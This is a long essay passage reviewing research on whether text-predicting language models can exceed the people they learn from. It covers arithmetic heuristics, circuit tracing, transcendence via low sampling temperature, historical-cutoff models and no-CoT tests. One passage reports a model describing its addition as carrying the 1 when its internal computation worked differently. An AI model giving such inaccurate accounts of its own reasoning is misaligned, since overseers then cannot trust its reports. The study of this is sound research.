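| 50,000 | 100,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 |

The general method is now the most efficient only above 70,000 examples, instead of 5,000. If the rules handle 99% of the examples, that threshold rises to 350,000. So the amount of text about a subject matters less than the number of cases in it that the easy rules get wrong. Developers can add such cases, but ordinary writing may contain few of them.

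Gradient descent also may not find a method in time, even if that method is the most efficient. In the clock experiments, grokking took much longer with fewer examples, and Varma and colleagues don't know why general circuits develop more slowly.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the same pattern in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters that saw most of its training text only once. They examined ten versions saved during training and counted a passage as memorised once its loss had become low and stayed low. Accuracy on related test questions rose only later, and the delay was longer for passages that the model had memorised late. The model had to memorise many more passages before its scores improved on mathematics and code than on common-sense questions.

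These results are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model started consistently answering them correctly, so each group's accuracy had to jump at some point. A passage could also count as memorised before the model had trained on it, because it was easy to predict.

Their observations of the experts are more informative. As training went on, the model sent different passages through increasingly similar sequences of experts, even when its loss on those passages had stopped changing. This suggests that the model was replacing separate ways of handling each passage with shared ones, and that this change wasn't visible in the loss.

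### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good place to look for shortcuts inside language models because the general procedure is well known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answered problems such as "226 − 68 =" in one forward pass. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In the later half of Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers.

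Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but many of the neurons each raise the probability of 158 a little, which makes it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and could match 91% of the important neurons to a rule.

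To check that the rules produced the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the problems the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and much less on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because the remaining rules still favoured the right answer.

The model used a set of rules that differs from both memorisation and the method that children learn at school. It can't have had a separate neuron for each sum, because there are about half a million additions with answers up to 1,000, and 3,200 neurons did most of the computation for each operation. The rules didn't cover everything, and the model made mistakes. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but they boosted the right answer slightly less.

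The rules also didn't look like a passing stage. Pythia's developers published versions from throughout its training, and across these the final set of rules built up gradually. Switching off the relevant rules ruined the answers of even the earliest version that was any good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no other mechanism that the rules had replaced or that was replacing them. Their results might not apply to every model, because the models they studied read numbers up to some limit as single tokens and so couldn't work through the digits one column at a time.

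### Two routes to one sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced similar computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a second network that imitates the model but has components that are easier to interpret. They mapped how these components influence each other, then tested their explanation by strengthening or suppressing the same components in the real model.

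To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a stored table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition but not how the network computed the sum.

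Each route alone is a shortcut, but together they give the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. A network that estimates well enough can solve every two-digit sum this way. The method doesn't extend to long numbers, because an estimate within 5 of a ten-digit answer already has nearly all the digits right. Whether the method counts as general therefore depends on the range of problems.

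The model also uses the component that combines a 6 and a 9 in text that looks nothing like a sum. The component becomes active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It also becomes active when the model predicts the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this component with the one for two 9s, the model predicted 1998 instead. This case doesn't fit Lunt's picture, in which each subject has its own copy of each idea.

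A model can also use general and local methods at the same time on the same question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first identifies Texas and then finds its capital, Austin. When the researchers replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step affects the answer. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so a correct answer alone wouldn't show which route produced it.

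When writing rhyming verse, the model used a procedure that looks beyond the next word. After a first line ending in "grab it", it represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes before writing the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the line's structure changed as well as its last word. In 25 other poems, they inserted the representation of a chosen word at the same point, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed it in the others.

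Sharing seems to become more common as models get larger. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its components between languages as a smaller model. Haiku uses largely the same machinery to answer a question about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. From Lunt's argument, we would expect larger models to share less, since they have more room for separate copies.

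These case studies show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. The method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they chose the clearest examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had further training after text prediction, so the findings don't show how much it learned from text prediction alone.

### Removing what only a few texts use

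Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated memory from reasoning across a set of tests. They used the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a particular direction. Curvature averaged over a lot of text is high for directions that many kinds of text rely on. It is low for a direction that serves only one memorised passage, because moving along it ruins the model's recall of that passage but hardly affects anything else.

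The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from parts of three layers in OLMo-2 7B. The original model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, while the edited model could complete 3.4%. They then compared the two models' scores on other tasks.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
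| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could therefore lose most of its memorised text and still reason about as well as before. One of the logic tests used an invented language, a little like pig Latin, whose rules appeared only in the prompt, so memory of the training text could hardly have helped. Accuracy fell far more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

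Arithmetic was among the abilities that the edit damaged most. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorised its sums or used directions too specialised to survive the edit. A large set of narrow rules like those that Nikankin and colleagues found would also be vulnerable to such an edit.

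The edit raised the loss on a varied collection of text by about 0.18 nats per token, three times the gap between the earlier trillion-parameter example and its fitted floor. Yet it did little harm to logical reasoning, which is more evidence that average loss is a poor guide to reasoning. But the researchers had chosen which layers to edit by testing which ones best suppressed recitation, so logical reasoning may have survived partly because it depends on other layers.

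### Tests with unlikely answers

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without examining the network's internals. A general procedure should work equally well whether or not its answer is likely text. For instance, someone who knows how to reverse a list of words can do it just as well when the result is nonsense.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues found that several language models fell short of this standard, and traced the problem to their training in next-word prediction. A year later, they repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did better than earlier ones, but it was still more accurate when the examples and tasks were more probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens on those. This sensitivity to probability therefore survived a good deal of further training, at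 least in this 2024 model.

People have a similar weakness. The Wason task, a classic psychology test, gives a rule, "if P, then Q", and four cards showing P, not P, Q and not Q. To test the rule, people need to turn over P and not Q, because only these could break it, but they often choose P and Q, the two the rule mentions. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with several models on such problems. Correct answers were more common with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The models, and people who took their time, were right more often than people who answered quickly.

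This undermines Lunt's premise that the human brain has the rules of logic in one place and applies them everywhere. If it did, the subject of a rule wouldn't affect how well people apply it. Sensitivity to familiar content shows that a reasoner isn't following a fully general procedure, but not that it is below human level.

### From Kepler to Newton

The most direct test of whether prediction leads to general laws uses Brahe's problem of predicting the planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position from the planets' earlier positions. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had never seen.

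They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five collections of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass, and didn't include the distance. The program found the correct law every time when it worked from the answers of a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

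The simulation ignored the pull of the planets on one another and on their sun, so a planet's mass had no effect on its path and the network arguably had no need for it. But Vafa and colleagues also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and again got a meaningless formula.

The researchers found something similar with the board game Othello. Several networks learned to predict moves, and about 90% or more of their top choices were legal. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it made mistakes, but even a wrong board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Predicting which moves are legal doesn't require telling such boards apart, so training did little to teach the network the difference.

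A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), changes how the planetary result should be interpreted. It points out that the original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. The network started training with no information that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places, and it never fully learned this. Without reliable positions, it couldn't work out distances or forces. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

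These networks did learn a law, but which one depended on how many earlier positions they could use. When a network could use 100, its internal activity contained the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost exactly, but the force only roughly. It seems to have fitted an ellipse to the path and continued along it, as Kepler might have done. The reverse was true when a network could use only the last two positions. Two are enough in Newton's physics because they give the planet's place and speed.

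The network that used Kepler's method predicted better, because a fit to many noisy points is more reliable than a calculation from two points. Training for prediction alone therefore favoured the less fundamental law, and the researchers got a network to use Newton's law only by withholding information from it.

The result partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares in the dispute about human level. They used Brahe's journal to argue that predicting a record can require a law that its author never found, and a small network did find such a law from positions alone, given suitable inputs. But even a great discovery can be a shortcut for other purposes. Fitting an ellipse goes wrong as soon as a third body pulls on the planet or a spacecraft fires its engine, whereas Newton's law still holds. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model with the underlying mechanism will cope with situations very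 different from its training examples.

### How far shortcuts can go

Shortcuts probably best explain why the same model can pass a hard examination and fail at a task that looks easier. The examination resembles much of the training text, while the easier task may break a rule that the model has relied on. This unevenness doesn't imply a ceiling at human level. Networks trained on text that people wrote have learned methods that no person uses, such as adding by combining an estimate with a table of last digits while planning a rhyme at the same time.

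A large enough set of partial rules can also be more reliable than a person who knows the correct method. Suppose the person gets 1% of steps wrong and the model's rules fail on 0.1%. If the errors are independent, the person will complete a 100-step problem without a mistake 37% of the time, and the model 90% of the time.

The weak point in this comparison is its assumption that errors are independent. People's slips are scattered, so they can usually find them by checking their work. But a shortcut fails on the same kind of unusual case every time, and a model that checks its answer with that shortcut will repeat the mistake. Such a model could do better than people on nearly all ordinary problems and still fail every time on a particular kind of rare problem. Average scores can hide this because tests, unlike original research, contain mostly ordinary problems.

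Lunt accepts that shallow methods can achieve a lot, and even calls 90% of human thought "glorified autocomplete". But he thinks the remaining 10% produces clever jokes, good business ideas and scientific breakthroughs, and that models are hopeless at that kind of thought. He predicts that at the end of 2027 AI still won't be able to make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The improved bound for the Riemann zeta function in August 2026, which used what Maynard called a new real idea, counts against this prediction. It is much weaker evidence about text prediction, because later training may have supplied general methods that the model didn't learn from prediction.

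## How models come to outperform the people they learned from

A network trained only to predict what people do can end up doing it better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *Transcendence* and defined it as the model's average score being higher than the best demonstrator's. This is compatible with the earlier chess example, in which a model that found the best move more often than its demonstrators would have a higher loss. Training still pulls the model towards the human frequencies, and the improvement comes from how people use the model afterwards.

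### Chess players under a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games from the chess site Lichess to train networks with 50 million parameters to predict the written record of each game, one character at a time. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. The records gave the moves and the result but not the players' ratings. The networks were never shown a board or given the rules.

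Each network then played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. When the networks chose moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities, none of them beat its cap. When they almost always chose the most probable move, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but the network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 takes about 95% of the points against one rated 1000.

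### What lowering the temperature does

The setting that made the difference is the temperature, T, which a user can change without any further training. The usual method raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them so that they add up to 1:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As T approaches zero, the most probable option takes all the probability.

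Suppose in some position the demonstrators choose the right move 60% of the time and each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. A perfect predictor assigns the moves these same probabilities. At T = 0.5 the formula squares them, which gives 0.36 for the right move and 0.01 for each wrong one. The model therefore plays the right move 0.36/0.40 = 90% of the time. In another position, 60% of the demonstrators make the same mistake and only 40% find the right move.

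| Temperature | Right move when errors are scattered | Right move when most people share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

When people's errors are scattered, the gain from lowering the temperature grows with the length of the task. At T = 0.5 the model gets ten independent decisions in a row right 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% at T = 1. But if the same mistake is the most common answer, lowering the temperature makes the model worse than the people it learned from, and at T = 0 it makes that mistake every time.

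Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can't beat its best demonstrator at a sampling temperature of 1 if all the demonstrators are equally likely to have supplied each example. Its choices are then an average of theirs, so its score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. If half the demonstrators are right 50% of the time and the other half 70%, the model is right 60% of the time.

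At low temperature, a model can outperform its demonstrator even if it learned from only one. If a person knows the right answers but sometimes slips at random, the model can give the same answers without the slips. This qualifies Dearnaley's claim that a model trained on people with low IQs would write no more intelligently than they do, since at low temperature it could leave out any mistakes they don't share. It also qualifies Cohen and Hutter's argument from indistinguishability. A player who never makes the blunders typical of a 1000-rated player is easy to tell from one, so a model run at low temperature is no longer set up to be indistinguishable from its demonstrators.

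In the chess games, most of the gain from lowering the sampling temperature came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a decisive moment, and different players blunder in different ways.

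They explain the network that failed in the same way. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. To check, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times. Moves were most varied in the games capped at 1000 and least varied in those capped at 1500. The measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Another possible explanation is that about 1500 was simply the best a network of this size could do without seeing the board. Variety also helps only when the right move is still the most common one.

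Zhang and colleagues caution that although their result shows that a model can remove errors, it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Three routes past the demonstrators

Removing errors is only one way a model can outperform every demonstrator. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two more: choosing the right expert for each question, and combining knowledge that no single expert had. The researchers tested all three in an invented world. They replaced the names in a network of facts based on Wikidata with fictional ones, so that no existing model could know the facts. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about the people and places in this world. The researchers then trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete the facts.

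To test averaging, researchers gave each expert a random share of the true facts and replaced the rest with wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong country. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts got more than 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. The true answer doesn't need a majority to be the most probable, because about 20 of the 100 experts give it and the other 80 are spread over so many wrong answers that none is as common. Averaging needs many experts whose errors are unrelated.

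Real errors are often related, since people outside a field tend to share its popular misconceptions. A model can still do well if experts write more about their own field than other people do. Take a doctor and a lawyer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, each scores 60%. If each wrote 80% of the text about their own field, a model that copied the text exactly would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, even at a temperature of 1. If they wrote equally about both fields, it would score 60%, no better than either of them. Abreu and colleagues prove the condition for two experts a and b:

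$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

Here r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is the probability that the expert is the one who wrote about it. The formula requires that, on the whole, better experts on a question are more likely to have written about it.

In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of 1% or 10% of the whole. With enough experts, the model came close to 100% accuracy, and its accuracy rose the more the experts kept to what they knew. But the false facts seem to have been random for each expert, so this was an easier test than one in which most people believe the same wrong thing.

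Combining knowledge was much harder. Each expert now knew one area, and each question required two facts from different areas. For example, a question might ask where a book's author was born, when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew the author's birthplace. The training text included 80,000 examples of two-step facts that lay within one expert's area, to show the model what such questions look like. A model with 1 billion parameters learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the two-step questions across areas correctly. Shortcuts such as naming the most common place would have scored 20%.

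More examples of two-step facts steadily improved the score, so this route needs text that shows many different combinations. Describing the single facts in more varied words raised the score from 34% to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer first helped most, raising the score above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the intermediate answer turns the problem back into choosing the right expert, because someone in the training text knew the answer to each step.

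### How far each route goes

Averaging people's answers and choosing the right expert for each question can both make a model much better than any individual it learned from, because everyone makes mistakes and nobody is an expert in everything. But neither method takes the model beyond what those people collectively know. Averaging fails when the most common answer is wrong, and choosing an expert fails when no expert knows the answer.

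Combining facts has no such obvious limit. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, and people have looked at hardly any of them. But most pairs reveal nothing useful, and any patient reader of both experts' paragraphs could have answered the experiment's questions. To surpass human readers as well as the writers, a model would need to recognise which combinations matter and build on them over many more than two steps.

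In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years, which may show how far models can get by combining existing ideas. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article about AI and scientific breakthroughs, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He adds that it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Models of this kind have usually been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result is little evidence of what prediction alone can do.

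Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model would presumably acquire an ability that it couldn't assemble from its demonstrators' knowledge. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) looked for a very simple case of this in *Nothing from Something*. They trained small networks on 10,000 sums such as "4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13", in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10, and then tested them on sums such as "2 + 6 + 0". None of the networks learned to do these, including those first trained on ordinary English text with the mathematics removed.

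Accuracy rose quickly once a few of the 10,000 sums contained zero. With 64 such sums, a network that had trained on English got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Networks that hadn't trained on English needed about twice as many examples to do as well. When the researchers varied which digit they left out, the networks did best when it was in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst when it was 0 or 9. This suggests that the networks could fill a gap between familiar numbers but not extend the range.

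The networks may have failed because they couldn't attach a meaning to an unfamiliar symbol, rather than because they lacked the idea of zero. Zeng and colleagues also tested two public models with 1 billion parameters, giving them new symbols for all the digits. Those models failed too, although their training text included plenty of mathematics and was full of zeros. The idea of zero was also hard for people, who took more than 2,000 years to get from the Babylonians' placeholder to a definition of zero as a number.

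### Models that stop at a given year

A more direct test is to train a model only on text from before some year and see whether it can make discoveries that people made later. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed using a 1911 cut-off and testing whether the model could come up with general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900. As 张 reports, Hla gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which helped lead him to general relativity. One of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, producing phrases that sounded like the physics of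 its time without connecting the observations.

Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because Hla knew which observations had turned out to matter, and choosing them was a large part of the original achievement. Hla also trained some versions further. One of them, described in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, had extra training on physics texts and then reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, so it is no longer a pure predictor.

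The largest model of this kind in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured its loss on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

They also tested whether models trained on such text could write Python, a programming language from the 1990s, after being given a few example programs in the prompt. This is close to Byrnes's thought experiment about a model that is given linear algebra only in its prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting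 each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This roughly matches Byrnes's prediction that a model could adapt worked examples without becoming fluent. But performance improved slowly with model size, and a few examples give a model much less to learn from than a textbook would.

Text from after the cut-off keeps getting into the training data, through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. A correct answer about a later discovery could therefore be recalled from such text.

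Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more trouble to prevent this in *A Language Model from 1913*. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from 54 billion tokens of text written between 1700 and 1913, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. When they taught it to follow instructions, they allowed only answers using words from the historical source, plus a short list of common function words. Like talkie, the model was worse at predicting events after its cut-off, whereas a modern model's loss stayed fairly flat.

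These models are weak, which makes their failures hard to interpret. On a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the 1913 model scored 28% and talkie 36%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion parameters, scored 52%. The gap is partly due to the modern subject matter of the questions and partly to poorly scanned training text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. A model that struggles with school science is unlikely to discover general relativity. Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed Hassabis's test, so failing it wouldn't show that a model is below human level, though a clean success would be strong evidence that a model trained to predict text can go beyond its sources.

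In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that stronger models would fail too. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had too little data to reach those assumptions by finding patterns, and he couldn't deduce them because they were the starting point. He needed a third kind of reasoning, abduction, which means inventing an explanation for a few puzzling facts. Zahavy thinks language models are "structurally incapable" of this without a physical model of the world to experiment in.

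The scarcity of data is a real problem for a predictor. Brahe's journal has thousands of entries that a better theory helps to predict, but before 1915, about the only known observation that general relativity would have predicted better was a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury. Under the allocation rule from Kulveit's argument, a theory that saves so few bits is hardly worth any capacity. This explains why training on prediction wouldn't put general relativity into the weights, but a trained model might still be able to work the theory out in a long chain of thought. Zahavy's argument from a single historical case can't rule that out.

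### Discoveries and false statements

The most encouraging results so far come from much smaller discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained modern open-weight models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's training data ended. The models made such discoveries, and made more when more of the facts in their training set appeared only once.

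The explanation comes from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If nearly every fact in a large sample appears many times, the sample probably contains most of the facts. If 20% of the entries are facts that appear only once, the next entry has about a 20% chance of being new. A well-calibrated model will therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in its training data.

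Most unseen statements are false, but some are plausible candidates. Suppose the training data give each candidate a chance of being true between α and β. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the expected share of true discoveries in the model's output is at most

$$\beta\,(\hat{\mu}+\mathrm{CE}+\epsilon)$$

where μ̂ is the share of one-off facts, CE is the model's calibration error and ε is a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. With 20% one-off facts, perfect calibration and β = 0.3, at most about 6% of the output can be discoveries. There is also a lower bound. If α is 0.1 and half of the model's unseen statements are arbitrary ones instead of plausible candidates, the bound is 0.1 × 0.5 × 20%, or about 1%.

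A model that makes discoveries also produces false statements. If its candidates have an average chance γ of being true, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each false candidate. At γ = 0.1, that is one discovery for every nine falsehoods, before counting the arbitrary statements. Someone then has to check which candidates are true, by laboratory experiment if necessary.

In this theory, discovery depends on almost the opposite kind of text from averaging. Averaging works best when many demonstrators repeat the same answer, and it can't check one-off facts. A more capable model could still improve on a weaker one trained on the same text by assigning less probability to arbitrary statements and picking the candidates most likely to be true, but only if the data single out those candidates. New materials resemble thousands of known ones, which give a model a good idea of what the next might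 look like. In 1911 there was no comparable set of theories from which a model could have predicted general relativity.

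## Whether the predictor is more capable than the characters it writes

Tests like these measure what a model writes, but the model may be capable of better work. Suppose a base model has to continue a weak student's physics essay. If it predicts well, it writes another weak paragraph, with the kinds of mistakes the student would make. The paragraph reflects how much physics the student knows, so it doesn't show how much the model has learned.

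### The network and its characters

The best-known account of this distinction is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains, early writers on AI risk had imagined agents that pursue their own goals, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT is instead a simulator, which continues text according to the patterns of language much as physics carries events forward according to physical law. The same network can produce characters as different as George Washington and Darth Vader, and Vader's threats don't show that the network wants to destroy anyone.

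As Dearnaley argued, a character can't be more capable than the network that writes it within a single forward pass, but it can be less capable by any amount. Over many forward passes, a character who reasons in writing can also solve problems that the network couldn't solve in one.

When a character makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the predictor knows better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know this is wrong and have intended the mistake, or may believe it too. Marks and colleagues think that when an AI assistant miscounts the R's in "strawberry", the predictor probably doesn't know the right number either.

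A network could have two kinds of ability that its ordinary output doesn't show. The first is ability that some writers of the training text had, which a better prompt should bring out. The second is ability that none of those writers had, but that the network learned because it helps with prediction. No human character would display this second kind, whatever the prompt. The dispute over whether predictors can stay at or below human level is mostly about the second kind, but there is much more evidence for the first.

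### Estimating who is writing

A model predicts better if it works out how able the author is. Suppose half of the people who take a quiz get 90% of the questions right and the other half get 20%. Before seeing any of a person's answers, a good predictor gives the first answer a 55% chance of being right. If it is right, the chance that the person is from the stronger half rises from 50% to 82%, and the chance that the next answer is right rises to 77%. If the first answer is wrong, those chances fall to 11% and 28%.

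A model that writes the answers itself will treat its own first answer as evidence in the same way, so one early mistake can make its later answers worse, even on questions it could have answered correctly.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found an estimate of the players' skill in the internal activity of a small network trained only to predict the text of chess games. Karvonen identified the pattern of activity that represented high skill and added it while the network was playing. This raised the network's win rate by up to 2.6 times without further training, so the network had been playing below its ability.

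The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect on larger models. Astral Codex Ten retells Janus's story of a user who asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The first time, GPT was only continuing a text that contained the question, and many such texts continue with bad answers. Marks and colleagues say that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because high-quality code isn't always the most probable continuation.

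A model's apparent knowledge can also depend on the author it is imitating. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. The model then also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. It had presumably retained the current number but become more likely to write as someone from the nineteenth century.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reportedly sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and it seemed to reason worse when it did. This may be another case of a character performing below the network's ability, since frightened people also reason badly. But difficult moments in the game could have caused both the panic and the bad reasoning.

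A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought the right prompt could make a model perform better than the people who wrote its training text. If the training text names the winner of each chess game before listing the moves, a user could write that White wins and get superhuman play from a good enough predictor. Another commenter replied that this would still be pattern matching on human games.

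A small calculation supports the reply. Suppose that in some position with White to move, 5% of players find a brilliant move and win 80% of the time, while the rest play an ordinary move and win half the time. The brilliant move then appears in 7.8% of the games White won, so telling the model that White wins raises the probability of that move only from 5% to 7.8%.

If the records give the result after the moves, the user can do better by trying each move in turn and asking the network how likely White is to win. The brilliant move scores 80% and the ordinary one 50%, so the user would choose the brilliant move every time. The network's predictions of results reflected the move's strength, though hardly any player it simulated would have played it. An ability that no character displays may therefore still be available to someone who asks for the right prediction. But these percentages describe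 games between people, so a trap that fools people but not Stockfish would score too well.

### In order to predict, or by predicting

Christiano compares a model's direct forecast with the step-by-step forecast of a person it simulates, to test where the model's ability comes from. The model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person will say. For example, it might work out how a news story ends and use that to predict the reporter's words. Or it might do that thinking by predicting what a person will say as they reason, so that its conclusion is right for the same reasons as the person's.

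In 2023 Christiano thought that the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable tasks was to have them copy the steps humans take. A model near the limit of perfect prediction would gain nothing from those steps except a tiny amount of extra computation.

A better answer on this test might come from extra computation alone, because writing out an argument gives the model more forward passes as well as human steps to copy. One way to check is to have the model read filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and its answer. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, 51% with filler, and 91% when it could write out its reasoning.

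Most of the improvement therefore depended on what the model wrote. But this doesn't prove that the model needed human methods, because written reasoning also allows a much longer chain of dependent steps than filler does.

### How much models can do without writing

According to the newest measurements, more of the ability is inside the network. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports September 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). Researchers used 37 sets of problems, 31 of which need only a very short answer, and told the model to give its final answer as the first token of its reply. The model produced no hidden reasoning.

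| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Following a chain of linked entries | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

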